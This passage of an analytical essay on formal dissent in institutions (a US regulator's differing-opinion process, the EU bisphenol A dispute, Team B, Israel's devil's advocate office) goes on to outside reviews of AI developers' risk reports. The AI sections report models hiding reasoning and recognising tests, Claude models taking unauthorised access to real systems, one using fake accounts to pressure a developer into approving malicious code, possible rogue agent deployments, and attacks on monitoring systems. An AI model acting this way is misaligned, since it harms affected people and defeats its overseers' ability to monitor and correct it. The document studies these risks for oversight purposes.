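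They also agreed that the number of filings is a poor measure of success. Filings may fall because people settle disagreements earlier or because they are afraid to object. NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration had not solved the problem either, and measured their own dissent programmes only through staff surveys.

To save time, Harrison recommended letting the responsible manager dispose of an opinion without a panel if it repeated an old issue, contained nothing new and had already received a thorough review that reached the right answer. Some rule like this is necessary, since one determined employee could otherwise occupy three experts indefinitely. The last condition is the weak point, because the manager who decides whether the earlier review was right may be the one whose judgement the employee disputes. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report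 on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) also called for hearing differing views without letting them take up disproportionate resources.

### The dispute over bisphenol A

European Union law requires scientific agencies that disagree with each other to explain why in public, though it does not require them to disagree. The best-documented case concerns bisphenol A, a chemical that passes into food in small amounts from some plastics and the linings of food cans. In April 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut the tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without expected harm, from 4,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight to 0.2. *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) noted that this reduction would essentially ban the chemical from food packaging.

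The European Medicines Agency (EMA) had objected when EFSA published a draft for comment. Bisphenol A mattered to the EMA because the chemical can be present in medicine containers and manufacturing equipment. The two agencies met in November 2022, failed to agree, and set out their differences in a joint report, EMA (2023).

The report is unusually precise about where EFSA and the EMA disagree. Both agencies accept that mice exposed to the chemical before birth had a higher proportion of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. EFSA treats the increase as harmful because these cells are involved in inflammatory diseases such as psoriasis and asthma. It had experts estimate the probability of a link and added a safety margin for the uncertainty. The EMA wants direct evidence that the increase leads to disease. It also points out that the effect did not appear in rats, but EFSA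 replies that the rat studies did not look at Th17 cells.

An official with no training in toxicology could learn from this exchange that a study following exposed animals to see whether they became ill might settle the argument. Counting the same cells in more mice would not, because nobody disputes the counts. The worried experts and the sceptics on AI risk needed a long project to identify the questions on which their disagreement depended. These two agencies identified such a question because the law made them write a document together.

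Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR, also disagreed with EFSA and set its own limit at 200 nanograms, a thousand times higher. Some of its objections were about particular experiments, which makes them easier to check:

- In the key study, the mice lived in polycarbonate cages, a plastic made from bisphenol A, and ate feed that nobody had tested for it. The dose they really received is therefore unclear.
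- EFSA converted mouse doses to human ones using blood measurements from one or two animals at a time, taken over one hour instead of 24. BfR thinks this alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.
- A large US study gave rats the chemical for two years and tested for more than 530 possible effects on the immune system. It found no harmful ones, even at doses 125 million times EFSA's new limit.

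The disagreement mattered for policy. EFSA estimated that people of all ages were consuming between a hundred and a thousand times its new limit, or very roughly 20 to 200 nanograms. Under BfR's limit, the case for a general health concern would have been much weaker.

The European Commission quickly sided with EFSA. By August 2023 it had begun work on a ban, according to two commissioners, Kyriakides and Sinkevicius (2023). The ban followed in December 2024, after a vote by the member states. The reasons stated in the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2024/3190* (2024) rest on EFSA's opinion and do not mention the EMA or BfR. The Commission also argued that it had to prohibit the chemical instead of restricting it, because no laboratory method could reliably measure the tiny amounts that a limit based on EFSA's figure would allow.

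A ban could have been sensible even if the Commission thought the dissenters were probably right. If EFSA had an even chance of being correct, and manufacturers could replace the chemical at a moderate price, precaution might be worth the expense. The Commission did exempt uses that were hard to replace, such as certain filters and the coatings of very large tanks. But since its published reasons leave out the dissent, readers cannot tell whether officials considered and rejected the objections or ignored them. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simple remedy. According to Harrison, a manager there who goes against the recommendation on a differing opinion must write a memo explaining why.

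It may never become clear who was right about bisphenol A. The diseases in question are common and have many causes, and the ban applies to everyone in the EU, which leaves no similar population still exposed for comparison. When a regulator acts on a warning about a small or delayed harm, it generally removes much of the evidence that could have tested the warning.

European legislators responded to this episode and others like it by trying to reduce disagreements between scientific bodies. According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025), divergent opinions had increased uncertainty for businesses and reduced public trust. EFSA must now look for potential disagreements early and try to resolve them with the other body. If the two still disagree, they must publish a joint report explaining why, including any differences in method. If they disagree about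 whether a substance meets the legal criteria for a hazard, the Commission can ask a third body, the European Chemicals Agency, to prepare a proposal.

The requirement to give reasons is a clear improvement, while the pressure to agree is harder to judge. Some disagreements are misunderstandings, which agencies should clear up before they publish. But if two agencies settle a real dispute by compromise, the decision-maker will see a single number and never learn that half the experts would have chosen one a thousand times higher. Agreement becomes less informative when the rules push people towards it, as with the laboratory whose dissenters keep quiet to protect their careers.

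### Team B

In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let a red team of outsiders write estimates of Soviet military power to compete with the agency's own. Members of the president's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board believed the CIA's estimates were too optimistic. Three panels worked on Soviet air defences, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. People who refer to Team B usually mean the panel on strategic objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes.

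Pipes's panel had full access to the secret intelligence the CIA's own analysts used, which most critics lack. But by the panel's own account, the organisers had deliberately picked members who took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the intelligence community did. The panel was therefore almost certain to conclude that the threat was worse than the CIA thought, and a president could learn very little from that conclusion. Any new evidence or specific error the panel found could still have been valuable. In 1978 the Senate's intelligence committee criticised the panel for representing only one part of the range of expert opinion.

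Several claims in Team B's 1976 report on Soviet strategy were specific enough to check later. Team B expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had about 235. Team B also looked for signs that the Soviet navy could detect submarines by means other than sound, found none, and suggested that the navy might have deployed such a system anyway. This was a mistake in reasoning as well as in fact, because if finding evidence of a system would have made its existence more likely, finding none must make it less likely, at least a little.

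Defenders of the panel reply that it understood Soviet military doctrine better than the CIA did, and that the agency had underestimated the number of Soviet missiles in the 1960s. Both points have some merit. But a 1989 CIA review found that the agency's estimates from 1974 to 1986 had consistently overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its nuclear forces. Critics who thought the estimates were too high would have been useful on that question, but nobody had appointed any.

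Team B's effect on policy is hard to isolate. The official estimate at the end of 1976 was more pessimistic than earlier ones, but participants disagreed about how much Team B influenced it. Leaks to the press made its conclusions public, and some of its members later held senior posts in the Reagan administration. An opposing group can influence policy for years through people who never check its predictions against what happened.

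### Israel's devil's advocate office

Israel's experience began with a sincere dissenter. In the first days of October 1973, Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer, wrote two papers arguing that an Egyptian military exercise might be cover for an attack, but his superior did not pass them on. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the failure, found that senior intelligence officers had clung to the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had better aircraft.

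Among the reforms that followed, military intelligence created a small office to argue against its own assessments, often called *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff can see the intelligence behind the main assessment and send their papers to senior officials without the approval of the analysts they criticise. This solved the problem that had stopped Siman-Tov's papers, but it did not ensure that anyone would believe what the office wrote.

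In the weeks before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the head of Israeli military intelligence's devil's advocate office warned more than once that Hamas might soon start a conflict, according to Israeli press reports. The army's own inquiry, published in February 2025, concluded that military intelligence had wrongly believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. The army had also obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack but had not considered it realistic.

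How much the office's warning should have changed its readers' minds depends on how often it gave similar warnings when nothing happened. Suppose an attack of this kind has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in any given week, and the office issues a warning before 80 of 100 attacks but also in 20 of 100 ordinary weeks. The likelihood ratio is a respectable 4, but a warning raises the chance of an attack that week only from 0.2 percent to 0.8 percent. No government would keep its reserves mobilised for months on that basis, though it might well keep extra troops at the border over a holiday weekend. An office whose job is to disagree should probably be judged by whether its papers lead to cheap precautions like this, since they will seldom justify expensive ones.

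The New York Times reported that in July 2023 an analyst pointed out that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the captured plan, and that a more senior officer dismissed the scenario as imaginary. If these accounts are accurate, the most specific warnings before both wars came from analysts who were sincerely worried by something they had noticed, while the appointed critic made a general argument. This fits the finding of Nemeth and colleagues that authentic dissenters affect a group more than appointed ones do. It also suggests that an appointed office could look for such analysts and take their evidence past superiors who would otherwise block it.

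### Failures, successes and missing cases

Both Israeli examples are famous because the warnings failed. Inquiries usually begin after a disaster, and investigators who search the files often find that somebody had objected, which makes dissent look more reliable than it is.

Suppose a government makes 1,000 decisions, of which 50 turn out badly. Somebody dissents from 30 percent of the bad decisions and 20 percent of the good ones. An inquiry into the 50 failures will find 15 cases in which a dissenter was right and officials ignored the warning. It will not look at the 190 good decisions that also had a dissenter. Of the 205 decisions with a dissenter, only 7 percent turn out badly, compared with 5 percent of all decisions. A government that reversed every decision with a dissenter would prevent 15 failures and give up 190 successes.

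The selection also hides cases where dissent worked. When an objection prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to investigate, and the decision-makers may not remember that they had another plan. Harrison's review pointed out that nobody can count how often NRC staff raise and settle disagreements in their ordinary work, before anyone files a form. If most of the benefit of a dissent channel comes from managers listening earlier because they know a formal objection is possible, the channel's files will show almost none of that benefit.

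Case histories are therefore useful for showing how dissent fails, such as when a superior held back a paper, the organisers of a panel chose its members for their opinions, or a decision left the objections unanswered. They are a poor guide to how often dissent is right, because measuring that requires a list of all the objections, including those that officials rejected and those that turned out to be wrong.

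The European chemicals agencies may be moving in this direction. EFSA's *One Substance One Assessment* (2026) lists a repository of inconsistencies as one topic for a new working group of member states, Commission officials and agencies. A complete repository would show how often the agencies disagree, but not which one is right when the harm is hard to observe.

Predictions with dates would help more. Team B's forecast of 500 bombers by 1984 was wrong, but it is one of the few claims in these cases that anyone could check, because it gave a number and a year. Devil's advocates can do the same without pretending to believe the assigned argument, by adding their own estimate of how likely the feared event is within a stated period. After 50 such papers, readers would know whether events the office gave a 10 percent chance happened about one time in ten. They would then have a reason to take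 its next warning more or less seriously.

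## The record of outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports

Outside review of a developer's risk report is the closest existing practice to an opposing brief on a frontier AI decision. The developer argues in writing that the danger from its AI systems is low. A reviewer reads the argument, sees some evidence that the public cannot, and publishes an account of where the argument fails. Most of the record concerns METR's reviews of risk reports by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR published five of these reviews between October 2025 and November 2026. In each, it agreed that the risk was low but found flaws in Anthropic's argument for that conclusion.

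METR is a critic rather than an advocate bound to one side. It may conclude that the developer is right, just as a scientific referee may recommend a paper, so its agreement can provide information that an assigned opponent's brief cannot.

### How a review works

In summer 2025 Anthropic wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports that its safety policy would require once its models became more capable. It covered *sabotage risk*, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that this risk was very low but not completely negligible for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when the drafting began.

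The report first made three general claims: that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, that it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and that it probably had no stable dangerous goals. It then went through nine ways sabotage might happen, such as a model leaving weaknesses in computer code for a later model to exploit.

METR received an unredacted draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on 20 August 2025, and soon afterwards a draft review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the next ten weeks, during which METR sent Anthropic a checklist of facts it would otherwise have had to assume, such as that nobody had trained the model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to confirm or deny each one, and METR followed up on five subjects in writing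 and in calls.

METR also asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and that employee's account broadly matched the checklist. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer models. A procedure like this is good at catching honest mistakes, but a developer determined to deceive its reviewers could probably do so.

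The reviewers also had to compare the full report with the redacted public version. They asked whether Anthropic's reasons for each redaction were sound, whether the redactions balanced its commercial interests fairly against openness, and whether any redacted passage mattered to METR's disagreements. They judged the redactions small and justified. Outsiders cannot check that judgement because they cannot read the redacted passages.

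### A question that changed the report

One item on the checklist turned out to be more important than Anthropic had realised. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called the *chain of thought*, and developers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing such intentions down, the model may learn to leave them out while still having them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this text. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

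Suppose a model with dangerous goals would reveal them in its written reasoning 90 percent of the time, and a harmless model would never show signs of such goals. Finding no signs in the reasoning then cuts the odds that the model has dangerous goals to a tenth of what they were. If training has taught the dangerous model to reveal its goals only half the time, finding no signs only halves the odds.

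This can happen without anyone lying. The staff had not looked closely until someone outside asked. The formal models mostly leave out this benefit of review, because the advisers in them have their information from the start.

METR's main disagreement with the published report was about unwritten reasoning. It thought Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, and might also learn to recognise a test, without writing any of this down. It considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities, and agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

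An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. Anthropic addressed many of them by changing its report, and the published review listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. According to Bowman and colleagues, the internal reviewers also agreed with the risk estimate but doubted some of the evidence, and the whole exercise contributed to changes in how Anthropic trains its models, intended to make their reasoning easier to monitor. Changes in training are better evidence of influence than changes in wording, although only Anthropic has vouched for them.

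### The same verdict on a weaker argument

In March 2026 METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, which covered a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it agreed outright with 9 of the 15 claims it rated, compared with 14 of 16 in October 2025. The number of claims with significant problems in the reasoning behind them rose from 3 to 8. A minister who read only the two conclusions would not have noticed these changes. The totals are only a rough guide, because the claims were not identical and some matter far more than others.

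The weakest part of the argument was the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from Anthropic's tests. METR marked its position as "uncertain". It accepted that the tests had found no evidence of such goals. But that result is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden them, and METR suspected that the model sometimes noticed it was being tested. METR also objected that the main evidence that the model's abilities were limited was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

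Some of the most informative exchanges took place in private. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at this than the report suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained undetected errors. In other cases, private answers led METR to downgrade or drop an objection.

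The next review was harsher. In its general risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development (R&D). In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The argument relied on another staff survey, which was small, with answer options that were too coarse and questions that were framed unhelpfully. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it automated the whole process.

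METR still accepted the conclusion, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It was persuaded by evidence that had arrived since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. Similarly, METR said in March that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

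This is a serious limitation for anyone who has to vote on a training run. Before training, no one has used the model, so a reviewer has neither of these reassurances. If METR had written its May review before the release, it might well have rejected the conclusion.

The absence of incidents was also weaker evidence than it seemed. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026, involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

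An incident had already occurred when METR wrote in March, though Anthropic did not find it for another five months. It happened during testing, not public use, and Anthropic says the model had been told it was in a simulation when a faulty setup connected it to the real internet. Still, how reassuring "no known incidents" is depends on how thoroughly the developer has searched for them. In its first review, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents. After the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

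### An argument over a threshold

Anthropic's next general report, in August 2026, ran to 186 pages. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the report raised its rating for the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of that assessment by Claude itself, an obvious weakness because the reviewer is one of the models being assessed or is closely related to one.

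METR reviewed two parts of the report separately, on very different terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized METR as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

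To review the section on automated research, METR had a private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

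One test in Anthropic's policy is whether progress has become twice as fast as it was before AI assistance. In August, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR studied the question separately and estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

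"Most" could mean anything from just over half of the increase to nearly all of it. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 60 percent of the increase, AI has made progress only 1.6 times as fast, which is below the threshold. If AI accounts for all of the increase, the models are exactly at the threshold. The starting point also matters, because researchers already had some help from AI in 2024. METR's estimate is for October, while the dispute is about July. Competent people could reasonably reach either conclusion from the same data.

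Both sides call the risk low, but if crossing the threshold triggered a duty to stop or to add safeguards, the members' decision would depend on the part of the review where METR and Anthropic disagreed. The August report also included a revised threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects developers to adjust such limits when crossing one seems harmless. He also thought better of Anthropic for the report because it disclosed alarming facts the company could have kept to itself.

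| Review | Access and terms | METR's verdict | Main disagreement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full report, internal review and private answers. Anthropic checked the text before publication and altered nothing | Agrees that risk is low | The model might reason badly without writing it down | Anthropic revised its account of training pressure and some of its training |
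| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Full report, internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic cut five passages from the public report | Agrees that risk is very low but not negligible | The model may notice tests, and little evidence limits its abilities | Anthropic sent METR a revised report, and private answers settled some objections |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Additional private material | Agrees that risk is very low, but finds the report inadequate to show it | Weak staff survey, and no allowance for partial automation | METR expected a revised public report but reached the same verdict in its updated review |
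| October 2026, misalignment | Internal report only. Anthropic could veto or redact, and did neither | Affirms that risk is low | Methodology | METR made minor edits to its own review after Anthropic's comments |
| November 2026, automated research | Private report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could redact private information | Agrees that risk is low | The models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold | METR published its own study of how far AI was speeding up research |

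### More access for reviewers, less for readers to check

In its November study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers go faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

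A year earlier, Anthropic's cuts had been small and METR had thought that few of them mattered. The reviewers now see far more, and outsiders can check less of what the reviewers rely on. Greater access doesn't turn a developer's claims into verifiable evidence for the public. It lets the public trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement if METR has less at stake, but the message that reaches the reader is still cheap talk. (Governments that owned a laboratory could insist on seeing the hidden pages.)

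On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's. The team has six members, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions they publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). EconoTimes also reported a caution from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

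Anthropic also pointed out that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The promise does not specify what the outsiders may see or what happens if they find a problem.

An earlier exercise suggests that reviewers working inside the company can produce new evidence, whereas the document reviews mostly showed where Anthropic's evidence was thin. In spring 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR reported that this uncovered several new vulnerabilities. A layperson can act on a vulnerability much more easily than on a weakness in an argument, because someone can repeat the attack after the repair to see whether it still works.

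### Four developers and a silent exit

METR has also tried a broader approach, assessing the danger directly instead of reviewing a developer's own report. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. They also supplied private information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

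METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment but could not have made one that was hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

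The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which METR considered a clear improvement on earlier arrangements. But any company could withdraw silently, for any reason, until it had approved the private information METR wanted to include. Readers would never have learned that such a company had joined, so the report, which names four companies, does not rule out that a fifth saw METR's private findings and left.

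Companies could redact or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had affected what it wrote. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

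Those editorial choices are defensible for an organisation that wants to be invited back, but they would frustrate a government trying to decide which developer's safety practices to copy.

### OpenAI, governments and other evaluators

OpenAI has also used METR, which evaluated its GPT-5.6 Sol model before release. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) described such work as additional evidence for claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, similarly says that outside assessments can confirm a developer's findings and supplement its expertise "where appropriate", though in practice the developer usually decides when they are appropriate.

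A government can get a developer to delay a model's public release so that the model can be assessed first. OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time for assessments of what the model could do, according to Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*. The public release followed on 9 July 2026. The US government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict two of its models because of their hacking abilities. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, by contrast, all appeared when the models were already in use, at least inside the company. The first took ten weeks, and the last appeared almost twelve weeks after the report it examined. A joint laboratory would have to delay its vote to benefit from reviews that slow.

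The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs its own tests, so it does not depend on an AI developer's account of what happened. Anthropic acknowledges in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs of the model. In one of those 9 runs, the model used fake accounts to pressure a software developer to approve malicious code.

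The institute and Anthropic published separate analyses on the same day in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because of better training or because the models recognised that they were being tested. If the newer models behave well only because they recognise tests, they should behave worse as the tests become harder to tell from real work. A reader without the technical background to judge between the two sides can therefore still see which experiment to ask for, as in the European dispute over bisphenol A.

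### Who chooses and pays the reviewers

A developer that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one. In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, and each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Accenture was already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly, though it said the money should come from a common pool or from governments. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also conceded that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

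Four weeks later, Anthropic listed independence among its requirements for evaluators, saying they should own no shares in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it also sells AI deployment services to businesses, and a harsh report on Claude would be bad for those sales.

METR is more financially independent. It is funded by donations, accepts no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier developers' employees. However, METR discloses that the companies give it large amounts of free access to their models. Much of its work would be impossible without this access.

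Reviewers can have social as well as financial ties to developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a building that also hosts some of them. An accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges argues that METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

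METR does lack authority, which matters a great deal if anyone thinks of it as a substitute for a regulator, but less if the aim is to inform somebody who has authority. A captured reviewer would hardly have told the public, as the May review did, that Anthropic's argument did not hold up. The subtler danger is that a reviewer may leave out information or never ask for it, without readers being able to tell.

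Staff size also limits METR to examining a few documents a year in depth, from one or two companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that outsiders still lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate, and that AI receives less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products or company accounts.

### What the law requires

Few laws require AI developers to give outside reviewers access. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* explains that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both build on companies' own safety policies. SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require them to involve any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further by committing its signatories to have independent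 evaluators test their riskiest models, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found.

When a law relies on company policies, anything vague in those policies makes the law vague too. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve such policies against 65 criteria. The policies contained a good deal of discretionary language, and often did not make clear who had the final decision or a veto. An outside reviewer has no one to take an objection to if the policy does not say who must answer it.

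Members of the US Congress have proposed stronger rules. One discussion draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, the news site Transformer reported in December 2026. None of these proposals had become law by then.

Without a legal duty, evaluations may not change what developers do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* expresses doubt that test results have much effect on companies' safeguards or on their decisions to train and release models. METR's reviews have, however, changed the text of Anthropic's reports and, by the company's own account, some of its training. They have not tested the harder case of whether a developer would hold back a release if a reviewer said the risk was too high.

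### How much a verdict tells a non-specialist

Five agreements out of five may mean that the reviewers approve almost anything or that the models were safe, and the verdicts alone cannot show which. In the example of the training run, the members think there is a 10 percent chance of danger and refuse above 25 percent. If a reviewer accepts the developer's conclusion for 95 of 100 safe runs and 60 of 100 dangerous ones, agreement would lower the members' estimate to 6.6 percent, and disagreement would raise it to 47 percent, enough to change the vote. If the reviewer instead accepted 90 of the 100 dangerous runs, neither verdict could change the vote, as with the staff's advice in the first example.

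Nobody knows which of these reviewers METR resembles, because it has not yet reviewed a case that later proved dangerous. Its willingness to criticise arguments is encouraging, but the ratio of 8 in this example applies only to rejecting an argument's conclusion.

The list of faults is hard to use directly. METR calls an issue "critical" if it is severe enough to make the reviewers significantly disagree with the main conclusion, so a finding of no critical issues only restates the reviewers' verdict. The number of "significant" issues depends more on how well the developer argued than on how dangerous the model is. A careful report on a risky system could have fewer of them than a careless report on a harmless one.

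A reviewer can say without contradiction that a risk report's conclusion is right but that the report does not show it, if the reviewer has evidence from elsewhere, as METR did in May. A minister who hears this should ask what that evidence was and whether similar evidence will exist before the next run. For Opus 4.6, the evidence was largely the experience of people using the model after its release, so a government voting on a successor should give more weight to METR's criticism of the argument than to its agreement with the conclusion.

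METR is free to agree with a developer, and nothing in the arrangement rewards it for spending another month on the case against a model once it has decided that the risk is low. A well-paid advocate for the opposing side would keep looking. But a reader cannot tell whether an advocate thinks its own best objection matters. METR grades its objections by how much they matter, and a non-specialist needs that grading more than a longer list.

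The developer can also help. In its first review, METR suggested that Anthropic specify which evidence was critical, meaning that its conclusion would change if that evidence had come out differently. A minister could check a short list of such evidence against the next set of test results without having to judge 186 pages of argument.

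## What opposing briefs, red teams and minority reports could tell the members of a joint AI laboratory

The members of the imagined joint laboratory think the larger training run has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, and they refuse any run whose chance is above 25 percent. Their staff want to go ahead. An objection can change the vote only if it is informative enough to raise the members' estimate above 25 percent, but the outcome also depends on who may raise it and how many governments it has to persuade. A laboratory's founding rules determine both, and so far most such rules exist only in proposals.

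### Advice and votes in the published proposals

In the "CERN for AI" plan from the Centre for Future Generations, a board of member representatives guards the laboratory's mission. Two expert boards, Mission Alignment and Scaling & Deployment, advise the members and give public feedback on how well the laboratory's work matches its goals and values. Publicity is an advantage because a director cannot easily hold back advice that is already public. The first members would be EU and EEA countries and partners such as the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Later members might join in tiers that protect sensitive technology, in which case some governments would probably see less of the evidence than others.

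Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes more exact voting rules. The nine founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would get votes according to their investment, and the United States would hold 52 percent. Most decisions would need a simple majority, but major ones would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would contract out AI development, so the people best placed to advise on a training run might work for a company that earns money from it.

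If a training run needed only a simple majority, the United States could approve it alone, even if an opposing brief persuaded all eight other founders. If the run counted as a major decision, the United States could block it alone, and so could any four founders, because the remaining five would fall short of the six required. A critic would then have to persuade either the United States or four other governments. The choice of which votes count as major may therefore matter more than who writes the opposing brief.

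Other proposals focus on why countries should join. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues that "bridge powers" between the United States and China should build frontier AI together to keep their sovereignty and gain influence over how the world governs AI. It cites CERN and Airbus as precedents. A government that joined for those reasons would already be biased towards believing staff who warned that a refusal meant falling behind.

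The European Future AI Initiative is the closest thing to a working example. The Centre for Future Generations had earlier thought another EU scheme, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, could become the research hub of the Centre's own plan if the EU designed it well. The new laboratory's members have only a few months to decide how they will hear objections before it opens.

### How international assessments record disagreement

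Two international bodies already summarise expert opinion on AI for governments. The older one produces the International AI Safety Report, which began at the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the rules for the first edition. The writers must state where experts agree, and where and why they disagree. The chair has the final word on the content. Governments nominate an advisory panel, whose members see a near-final draft. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

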